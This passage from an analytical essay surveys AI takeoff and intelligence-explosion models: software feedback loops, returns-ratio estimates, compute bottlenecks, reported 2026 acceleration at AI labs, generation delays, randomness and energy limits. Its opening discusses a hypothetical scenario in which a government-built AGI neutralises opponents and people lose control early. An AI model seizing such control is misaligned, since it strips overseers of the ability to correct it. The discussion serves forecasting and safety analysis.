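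Christiano's doubling test could then give a misleading result. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output still doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The test counts this as a slow takeoff, although people lost control early and suddenly.

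Kokotajlo also gives the historical example of European powers, which ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, although world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. One reader objected that growth in the leading countries was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, roughly twice as fast as the world's. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than GWP, because it would probably accelerate first, but he thought most of his argument still applied.

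His argument is persuasive about loss of control, although it relies on imagined scenarios and he doesn't claim to show which order is more likely. It doesn't undermine hyperbolic models as descriptions of output, since they don't predict who controls AI. But it suggests that a slow takeoff might not give the several years' warning some people hope for, because the decisive change might happen before the four-year doubling is complete. The low adoption figures of 2026 aren't much reassurance either, because an AI system could take control of a government without most businesses having adopted it.

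## Feedback within AI research and its link to world output

If better software lets the same chips do more AI research, and that research leads to even better software, progress could accelerate without new chips or factories. Researchers call this possibility a software intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

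### The software feedback loop

In this loop, $A$ stands for software efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of computing power, and $C$ for the computing power that a company uses for research. If AI does all the research, then the amount of research labour, as Ord writes it, is

$$L = C A.$$

A company that doubles its software efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

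$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,(CA)^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta} = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

When $C$ is fixed, this is the plain hyperbolic law with rate constant $\delta C^{\lambda}$ and scale exponent $B = \lambda-\beta$. When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by $2^{\beta}$. The growth rate therefore rises if the returns ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1, while below 1 AI still improves itself, but by a smaller percentage each year. This $B$ describes software efficiency, so it is not comparable with Roodman's 0.55 for world output.

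The automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of human researchers that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, and they assume that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

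Ord calls this process a labour explosion because AI workers in the equation become more numerous but not more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. Tadepalli objects to treating the quantity of researchers as a substitute for their quality. In the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on GPT models. This objection is less serious if AI already matches the best human researchers when the loop starts, but it is a good reason not to apply the equation to the weaker systems that come before.

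### Estimating the returns ratio

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the returns ratio in 2025 to examine whether automated AI research could run away. The usual way to estimate it is to compare how quickly software has improved with how quickly research effort has grown. If efficiency has grown at a constant rate $g_A$ while research effort grew at the rate $g_R$, the extra effort must have exactly made up for ideas getting harder to find. That means $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$, and therefore

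$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}.$$

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied this idea to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and software efficiency by estimates of how quickly the resources needed to train a system to a given standard had fallen. Their central estimates of the ratio were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval was 1.069 to 3.212 for language models, and 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708 for the other two fields. The evidence therefore favours a ratio above 1, but only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

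Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. In continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1 per year. Computing accounted for about two thirds of research spending, so

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67\times 1.3 + 0.33\times 0.85} \approx 0.96.$$

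This is slightly below 1, although the estimate for language models was the highest when Ho and Whitfill counted papers. Neither measure is good. Counting papers on language models leaves out work in other fields, such as the computer vision research that inspired part of the design of modern language models. Counting OpenAI's resources leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would reduce $g_R$ and raise the ratio.

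Chan and colleagues point to other errors that could make the estimates too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements work well only in large systems, so some of the gains attributed to software may have needed more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise the ratio. The estimates also use training efficiency, although the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently a trained system runs.

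### How quickly software would accelerate

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three fields and get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $B$ is 0.39. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the growth rate increases tenfold in about 17 months.

On a hyperbola, the growth rate is ten times as high when a tenth of the time to the singularity is left, so the singularity in this example comes at 19 months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, get the same date for a smooth path and use these values to study how chance would spread out the dates. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, they get 16.7 months, because the first doubling takes less than 4.5 months. They regard the numbers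 as illustrations, not forecasts.

The next table shows how much the result depends on the ratio. It keeps $\beta$ at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| Returns ratio | $B$ | Growth rate after efficiency doubles | Rise in efficiency before growth is ten times as fast | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | −0.28 | 17% lower | never happens | never happens |
| 1 | 0 | unchanged | never happens | never happens |
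| 1.2 | 0.20 | 15% higher | 90,000 times | 31 months |
| 1.39 | 0.39 | 31% higher | 370 times | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 88% higher | 13 times | 9 months |
| 2.09 | 1.1 | 115% higher | 8 times | 8 months |

The lowest and highest ratios, 0.727 and 2.094, are the ends of the 90% interval, so the data from this single field are consistent with anything from a slowdown to a tenfold acceleration in eight months. If the ratio is only slightly above 1, progress speeds up only gradually as software improves. At 1.2, software would have to become 90,000 times as efficient before progress was ten times as fast, and it might reach physical limits first. For comparison, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms made it about 700 times cheaper to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an early OpenAI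 model.

A $\lambda$ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of discovery, when one would expect some of them to duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the data determine the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ better than either number alone. The ratio is enough to decide whether growth speeds up, but the pace of the acceleration depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$. If $\lambda$ were 1 and the ratio stayed at 1.39, $B$ would be 0.28 and the tenfold acceleration would take 23 months.

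The 4.5-month doubling time is also shorter than the 7.5 months implied by the growth rate of 1.1 that Ho and Whitfill used for language models. With a 7.5-month doubling time and a $\lambda$ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes a little over three years. The calculation errs in the other direction by starting from today's pace of progress, because software would probably improve much faster from the first day if a company suddenly had millions of capable AI researchers.

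### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to train models that test their ideas, as well as to think, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. If research input is the product of experimental computing raised to the power two thirds and labour raised to the power one third, in line with OpenAI's spending, then doubling the number of AI researchers while computing stays fixed raises research input by only 26%. The effective returns ratio is then a third of the original, so the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6. Ho and Whitfill conclude that all their estimates would fall below 1, and software progress would slow down after automation instead of accelerating.

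This assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. If it can't, there is a ceiling on the speed of research. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives an example in which an unlimited number of superintelligent AI systems could speed up software progress only about 30-fold, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between labour and computing. If both count equally at the start, an elasticity of 0.7 lowers the ceiling to about 5-fold, while 0.9 raises it to about 500-fold. Davidson quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly research depends on having both.

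Even the 30-fold ceiling allows a large acceleration. With the same formula, a workforce a thousand times as large would do research about ten times as fast, if ideas got no harder to find. The bottleneck would stop the process from continuing to infinity, but many years of progress might still happen in a short time.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing in 2025. They found that the two were good substitutes if experiments could be any size, but strong complements if useful experiments had to grow with the largest training runs. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models.

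There are some reasons to think software progress could continue with fixed computing power. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and better researchers might learn to do it more reliably. The ratio of researchers to computing power has also changed by orders of magnitude over the field's history without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this argument fairly convincing against a simple limit on total computing power, but less so against a limit on experiments near the size of the largest models. I think that is right, because past researchers could always expect larger training runs, which would not be possible in a software explosion with fixed computing power.

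Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle the question. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. These tests would provide much better evidence than counting papers, but the second would require enough chips for a very large training run, which few organisations have.

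### Adding hardware and the rest of the economy

Computing power can also grow, because AI can help design better chips and a richer economy can afford more of them. Davidson and colleagues model several fields of research that improve each other. Better software provides more AI labour for hardware research, better hardware runs more AI labour for software research, and better general technology raises output, which pays for research in every field. They find that growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

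A simplified case with only software and hardware shows how the loops combine. AI labour depends on the product of software efficiency and hardware efficiency, so it grows at the sum of their growth rates, $g_S+g_H$. Let $\alpha_S$ be AI's weight in software research, with human effort fixed. Software can then improve at a steady rate only if

$$g_S = \alpha_S\,\frac{\lambda_S}{\beta_S}\,(g_S+g_H),$$

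and the same applies to hardware. Adding the two equations shows that growth speeds up if

$$\alpha_S\,\frac{\lambda_S}{\beta_S} + \alpha_H\,\frac{\lambda_H}{\beta_H} > 1.$$

If AI does all software research but the returns ratio there is only 0.8, software progress slows down unless something else changes. If hardware research has a ratio of 2 and AI's weight in it is 15%, hardware adds 0.3, which brings the sum to 1.1, and growth in both accelerates. So a software ratio below 1 does not rule out an explosion, although one that needs new chips can't go faster than people or robots can build and equip factories.

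In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. Output explodes along with AI labour because AI also improves general technology and the economy reinvests the gains. The result is better evidence of how little automation outside software the feedback loops require than of when a singularity might happen, because the automation is an input to the simulation.

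### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In a runaway process, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, AI's contribution to research would keep progress accelerating even if companies stopped adding chips and people. They calculate that this would require a one-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain since coding agents appeared at 9%, though it has been rising.

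If human effort and computing keep growing steadily, a loop that stays at 9/15, or 60%, of the required strength would still eventually make software improve about two and a half times as fast as it would without AI's help. Each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain 60% as large, then one 36% as large, and so on, for a total of $1/(1-0.6)$ times the original gain. A doubling in the speed of progress therefore doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining.

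In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. This is the strongest public evidence that the feedback loop already matters, because METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

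Estimating $B$ from such a result also requires knowing how much software efficiency rose over the same period. If growth doubled while efficiency quadrupled, $B$ would be 0.5, and if efficiency rose 16-fold, it would be 0.25. This calculation would be valid only if the company had kept the same chips and staff throughout. Anthropic was expanding both, so the estimate of the loop's effect would include some of the effect of extra spending. Performance on well-specified tasks is also not the same as software efficiency.

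Progress at OpenAI seems to have sped up even more by another measure. The company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. The text in this case was OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would have suggested a slowdown. But loss depends on computing and data as well as algorithms, and a lower loss doesn't translate into a known number of additional researchers, so a sevenfold change in its slope could correspond to many different values of $B$.

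In a more direct attempt to measure automation, Anthropic estimated that the share of its research and development work done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It corresponds most closely to AI's weight in research, $\alpha_S$ in the earlier formula, though a share of work is not quite the same as a weight in production. It does not measure how hard the remaining ideas are to find.

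OpenAI's figure for AI use has the same limitation. By mid-August the company's coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues stress that this is not an estimate of effective research labour, the returns ratio or $B$. An agent that spends three days on failed experiments adds as much to the total as one that spends three days making a discovery.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's report of October 2026 found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both claims could be true if AI's help was compensating for ideas becoming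 harder to find. The report is evidence against a strong acceleration at one company up to October, but it doesn't show that $B$ is zero or negative. Steady growth could reflect weak feedback combined with more spending, and equal gains on a capability index need not correspond to equal percentage gains in efficiency.

So something has sped up at Anthropic and OpenAI, though this is much less clear at Google DeepMind. A useful estimate of the returns ratio would require figures that AI companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how research spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI systems.

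### From better software to more output

Even if the software loop did run away, world output might respond much less, partly because AI could improve mainly at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising a training algorithm, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires. An AI system can quickly test a change to its own code, but in biology, as Chan and colleagues point out, it may have to wait for slower and more expensive real-world results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* likewise describes a software explosion inside a data centre as a rapid rise in AI's research ability, and treats its abilities at remote economic tasks separately.

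Companies might also choose to use their AI for research instead of serving customers, since the same chips can't do both at once. Ho and Whitfill suggest that AI companies might concentrate on automating AI research before most of the world notices. If so, their revenue growth could even slow while their software improves fastest.

Research outside AI would be harder to accelerate for another reason. The returns ratio for the whole economy is only about a third, using Jones and Tonetti's values of $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 3$. If AI took over all the research behind general technology, starting with a workforce the size of today's research effort and growing 370-fold along the 17-month path above, it would do as much work in those 17 months as the original workforce would in 36 years. If technology had been improving by 1% a year beforehand, it would improve by about 28% over the 17 months,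 or 19% a year, because ideas get harder to find. That would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards but still below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. The estimate also assumes that no experiment takes longer to run than the AI takes to think of it.

Most output also requires physical equipment, which is why Davidson guessed that even unlimited AGI would raise world output only about sixfold without more equipment. The economy could then use its extra output to build more. Suppose the world's machines and buildings are worth three years of output, and people invest a quarter of output each year. If output rose sixfold, investing the same share would expand the stock of equipment by 50% a year, before accounting for wear. With capital's share of income at 42%, this would add about 21% a year to output at first. If robots could do the remaining physical work, output could grow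 about as fast as the stock of equipment. A software explosion that ended after a few months could therefore still lead to explosive growth in output, but only if AI became useful for most work and businesses adopted it.

Demand also limits the gain. If accounting became 100 times cheaper and its price elasticity of demand were 0.5, businesses would buy only ten times as much of it and spend a tenth of what they spend now. Accounting would then shrink as a share of the economy, as Baumol observed of other fast-improving industries.

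Epoch AI argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from automating a broad range of work rather than from research and development. Much of past growth came from investment in equipment and from improvements that people made while doing ordinary jobs, and automating formal research would leave these sources of growth largely unchanged. In a review that supports this argument, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could then build more machines, while automating research would speed up this rise but might not be enough to cause it.

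Epoch AI also argued that research requires such a wide range of skills that an AI system able to take over all of it could do most other jobs too. On that view, research and the wider economy would be automated fairly close together. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, partly because it has many clear measures of success and takes place inside companies that know the job better than anyone. Their view seems more likely to hold for AI research, whatever happens in medicine or engineering. In that case, AI software could improve extraordinarily fast for a year or more while world output grew at close to its normal rate.

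## How delays, physical limits and chance change the result

A singularity in a growth model is the latest date by which some factor missing from the equation must make growth depart from the model. We can't infer from the model which factor that will be, or how much earlier the departure will happen.

Johansen and Sornette interpret a singularity as a sign that a change of regime is approaching, similar to a phase transition such as water boiling. They expect friction and the limited size of any real system to smooth out the sharp change. They consider the 80-year gap between the peak of population growth and their singularity small because it is 4% of the two thousand years they studied. But 80 years is about a human lifetime, so their interpretation is little help in dating a takeoff.

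A few quantities can become infinite. A machine's mean time between failures, for example, would be infinite if engineers eliminated every fault. Ord points out that METR's time horizon works in much the same way. It would be infinite for an AI system that never failed at the kinds of task in the benchmark, even if that system was still worse than people at other work. An infinite time horizon would therefore not be evidence that output was about to explode.

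### What Roodman's equation leaves out

Roodman names three omissions that could matter as growth speeds up. One is the fact that real investment comes in steps. The example is an economy that starts with one unit of every input, including technology, and produces one unit of output a year. In each generation, every input grows by as many units as the economy produced per year at the start of that generation. Doubling all the inputs except technology doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again. Each input therefore rises from 1 to 2, 6 and then 42 units, while yearly output rises from 1 to 4, 36 and then 1,764.

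If the same economy reinvested continuously, its output would follow a hyperbola with a $B$ of 0.5 and become infinite after exactly one generation. By then, output is only four times as large with one round of investment per generation, and 38 times as large with ten smaller rounds. Any finite number of rounds gives a finite, though possibly enormous, result. Roodman suggests that treating growth as continuous may be accurate enough at 1% a year but perhaps not at 1% an hour.

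The equation also assumes that people keep dividing output between consumption and investment in the same way, however much their circumstances change. They might invest less because they expect to be far richer soon, or more because returns are so high. There is a precedent for such a change in behavior: falling birth rates ended hyperbolic population growth even though the population had not reached any physical limit.

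The third omission is natural resources. Roodman argues that the flow of usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior effectively caps output. Holding resources fixed does not stop the explosion in his model, because they have a weight of only 0.1 in production and better technology can compensate for the fixed supply. He therefore simulated an economy that uses up resources while they regrow by 0.1% a year. This regrowth brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. But once output takes off, the economy consumes resources much faster than they recover, and output collapses to zero.

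Nobody in the simulation responds to the shortage by conserving resources or finding substitutes, and Roodman hopes that the scenario is unrealistic. The simulation still shows that a model can reproduce the long historical acceleration without predicting infinite output. The impossible prediction of infinite output in the simplest models therefore does not justify rejecting every model in which growth accelerates.

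### Acceleration without a singularity

Ord considers growth laws of the general form $dA/dt = f(A)$, where $A$ is AI capability and $f$ can be any positive function. Rising from $A$ to $A + dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, so the time needed to become infinite is

$$t_s = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

A singularity occurs only if this integral is finite. For the hyperbolic law, $f(A) = rA^{1+B}$, it equals $A_0^{-B}/(Br)$. For $f(A) = A\log A$ it is infinite, so $A$ is finite at every date even though its growth rate, $\log A$, rises without limit. In this case $A$ grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially.

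A law like this could apply if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution was proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this kind of law to a hyperbola because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

The difference can be very large in the long run. Take two economies that both grow by 3% a year now and by 6% once output has quadrupled. In the first, the growth rate doubles each time output quadruples, as on a hyperbola with a $B$ of 0.5. In the second, it rises by three percentage points each time. Both reach 6% in a little over 30 years. The first economy's output becomes infinite in year 67, when the second is growing by about 13% a year. The second doesn't reach 30% growth until year 106.

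Only a narrow range of functions lies between exponential growth and a singularity, and $f$ could easily fall outside it if ideas get slightly harder to find. Ord would consider this range little more than a curiosity if feedback were continuous, but delays in feedback make acceleration without a singularity much more likely.

### Generation time

An AI system has to finish helping to build its successor before the successor can start on the next one. The time each round takes is called the generation time. If every round takes at least a month, there can be at most 120 rounds in ten years. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability after ten years is finite, however large the improvements are.

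A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time. Ord shows that one occurs if and only if the rounds shorten fast enough for their total duration to be finite and capability grows without bound. Adding the same amount of capability in every round is enough if the rounds shorten quickly enough.

He takes an example from a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over all the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The time to infinite speed is

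$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

In practice, better chips have needed growing amounts of labour and capital, and a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture. The next table shows the effect of a minimum doubling time.

| Shortest possible doubling | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| no minimum | infinite | undefined | undefined |
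| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times | 4-fold |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 64 times | 260,000 times | 4,096-fold |
| 1 week | 256 times | $10^{18}$ times | $5 \times 10^{15}$-fold |

Any minimum removes the singularity and eventually makes growth exponential. But with a minimum of a week, computers would very soon need to be faster than physics could plausibly allow, so some other limit would have to stop the process.

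Generation times can also shrink towards zero too slowly for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. If successive generations took 1 year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, about 12,000 would fit into the first ten years, but the whole series would take infinitely long. If they took 1 year, a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the whole series would finish in about 20 months.

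Checking this condition requires generation times, because doubling times can shrink towards zero without a singularity. Suppose that each generation takes a year, and that successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. The doubling time falls from twelve months to six, three and one and a half, and continues towards zero. Growth accelerates, but there is no singularity because only one generation fits into each year.

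Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and improving the main training process of a language model takes months. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools account for only a small part of its capability, so the gains would probably run out if nothing else improved. Ord relies on judgement about these processes because nobody has published systematic measurements of how their durations are changing. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report such measurements.

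If each round multiplies capability by a constant factor, Ord expects four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth.
2. AI does more of the research and generation times fall, so the growth rate rises.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling could be well below the greatest intelligence that physics allows, because silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might stop yielding improvements first. A hyperbola could fit the second phase closely, but only until generation times stopped falling, which might happen long before capability reached its ceiling.

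None of this makes the process slow. If AI made research ten times as fast, companies would make a decade of progress every year, even if the growth curve kept the same shape.

### A fixed delay in the software loop

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay to the equation for software research. An improvement enlarges the AI workforce only after a company has trained and deployed the new system. If that takes a time $\tau$, the law becomes

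$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\,\bigl(k\,A(t-\tau)\bigr)^{\lambda},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants. The difficulty of finding ideas depends on the software that exists now, but the size of the workforce depends on the software of $\tau$ months ago.

Any fixed delay prevents a singularity in this model. With a delay of three months, the software that already exists determines the workforce for the next three months, so progress in that time is finite. The same is true of each later three-month period.

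Growth still becomes extremely fast if the returns ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of efficiency grows by a factor of $\lambda/\beta$ every $\tau$ months. With a ratio of 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that was 1,000 times as efficient as at the start would be a million times as efficient about six months later and a trillion times as efficient about six months after that.

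The delay also makes a big difference much earlier. Without it, efficiency in the earlier example with a 4.5-month doubling time reaches infinity after 16.7 months. With the three-month delay, efficiency is only about ten times its starting value by then, and about 50 times after two years. These figures assume that software wasn't improving before the start, which makes the early growth somewhat too slow. Even so, a delay of a few months can postpone most of the acceleration by a year or more.

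The result depends on there being a delay before any improvement helps with research. If some improvements helped immediately, or if AI kept shortening the delay, a singularity might be possible again. Ord's condition also applies to a shortening delay, which would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

Companies could also slow the loop by moving AI workers to other tasks, such as safety research. In the model without a delay, moving half of them would make the wait for the singularity 2.6 times as long but wouldn't prevent it. Keeping growth exponential instead of explosive would require moving a rising share of them, reaching 47% when software was ten times as efficient and 85% when it was 1,000 times as efficient.

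### How chance spreads out the date

The equations so far give a single date, but research depends partly on luck. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea raises efficiency by a fixed percentage, and ideas arrive at an average rate proportional to $A^B$. This version has no delay. A singularity is certain if the returns ratio is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so chance affects only its date. The table uses a $B$ of 0.39 and the same initial growth as before.

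| Gain from each idea | Average wait for the singularity | Middle 90% of outcomes | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

With many small ideas, good and bad luck nearly cancel out. With a few large ones, the date depends heavily on how long the earliest ideas take, because later ones arrive much faster. There is no obvious way to measure the size of an idea in real AI research, so we don't know which row applies.

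As the singularity approaches, the uncertainty in this model's forecasts shrinks only in proportion to the average time left. If each idea doubles efficiency, that average is always 4.2 times the expected wait for the next doubling. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready has to start while the expected wait is still at least 5.6 months. In the example, the wait is already only 4.5 months at the start, so the government would be too late.

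Uncertainty about the returns ratio matters more than luck. Li and colleagues give the ratio an illustrative probability distribution whose middle 90% runs from 0.727 to 2.094, a range that matches one of the estimates in the previous section. Under this distribution, there is a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1, which would produce an explosion. If an explosion happens, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years. These waiting times don't account for luck in individual ideas.

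That interval comes from only one of the three research fields with estimates. Repeating the calculation with the other two gives very different answers.

| 90% interval for the returns ratio | Chance of an explosion | Median wait if it happens | Chance that the wait exceeds five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.380 to 2.708 | 51% | 13 months | 13% |
| 0.727 to 2.094 | 74% | 17 months | 15% |
| 1.069 to 3.212 (language models) | 97% | 7 months | 3% |

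The chance of an explosion therefore ranges from about even to nearly certain, depending on the choice of field. All three rows leave out both delays and shortages of computing power for experiments, either of which could prevent the singularity.

The long waits come from ratios barely above 1. If $B$ were 0.01, the singularity would be 54 years away. The distribution used by Li and colleagues puts enough probability on values this close to zero that the average wait is infinite, even though every explosion happens at a finite date. The median wait is a much better summary.

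### Recognising an explosion early

Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the growth law. The integral for $t_s$ runs to infinity, so it depends on how growth responds at capability levels that nobody has yet observed. Evidence that growth is speeding up with size makes an explosion more likely, but $f$ could change later.

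While the two economies quadruple over a little more than 30 years, their growth rates at the same level of output never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points. The IMF's growth figures for 2025 and 2026 differ by more than that. Even with thirty years of perfect data, an economist might well be unable to tell which economy's output was heading for infinity.

Ord also gives the example of a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, capability would grow as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, which is finite at every date. One way to test for hyperbolic growth is to divide 1 by the growth rate. If growth is hyperbolic, the result falls by the same amount each month, but here it falls from 10 to 5 and then to 3.3. These figures are therefore evidence of super-exponential growth but evidence against hyperbolic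 growth.

The choice of scale can also mislead. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a given opponent have improved exponentially. Taking logarithms can make super-exponential growth look ordinary, but it can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite.

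Li and colleagues calculate how much evidence an observer would need in a strongly favourable case. The observer sees every idea as it arrives, knows the initial rate, and has to decide only between steady progress and an acceleration of a known size. The table shows how many ideas it takes, when progress is in fact accelerating, to keep the chance of mistaking either one for the other at or below 5%.

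| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until then | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days |

If progress consists of many small ideas, the observer can recognise an explosion with more than half the time to the singularity left, but if each idea doubles efficiency, the observer recognises it less than two months before the singularity on average.

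Real observers would do worse. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest, but don't prove, that an observer who didn't know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough. Outsiders also see papers and model releases instead of a complete list of useful ideas, and some results turn out to be wrong. But a real observer could learn from evidence that the test excludes, such as how much of the research AI is doing or how long each generation takes.

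### Energy

Physical limits apply more directly to world output than to software. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. Heat from the Earth's interior adds only about 50 terawatts. If energy use grew in line with output, it would equal the absorbed sunlight in about 290 years at 3% growth, 33 years at 30% growth, and less than 13 years if output doubled every year.

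On a hyperbola with a $B$ of 0.5 that starts at 3% annual growth, the economy would be growing by 230% a year once output had risen 6,000-fold, and the singularity would be only ten months away. An energy limit at that level of output would therefore take effect only near the end of such a steep hyperbola. With a $B$ of 0.2, the economy would reach the limit before its size alone had raised growth to 30% a year.

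Nuclear fusion could supply more energy than sunlight, but it would also heat the planet. Epoch AI estimates that energy use could rise about 1,000-fold, which would be 20,000 terawatts. If all of it came from fusion, the Earth would have to give off a sixth more heat than it does now, which would warm it by roughly 10°C even without any effect on clouds or ice. Solar panels would cause much less warming, because the Earth already absorbs most of the sunlight they would use. An economy could also produce more with each unit of energy, or move some of its industry into space.

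Expansion into space would not restore hyperbolic growth. Ord notes that the solar system has only one star and that growth beyond it would be cubic at best, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of time. An economy that grew in proportion to this volume would be growing by 3% a year after a century of expansion and by 0.3% a year after a thousand years.

### How fast factories can reproduce

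A limit on energy restricts how large the economy can become, while the time it takes to build equipment restricts how fast it can grow. Suppose that robots and factories can make everything needed for more robots and factories. Let $m$ be the new equipment they make each year as a multiple of the existing stock, and let $\tau$ be the time before new equipment is ready for use. If nothing wears out, the stock eventually grows at a constant rate $g$ that satisfies

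$$g = m\,e^{-g\tau}.$$

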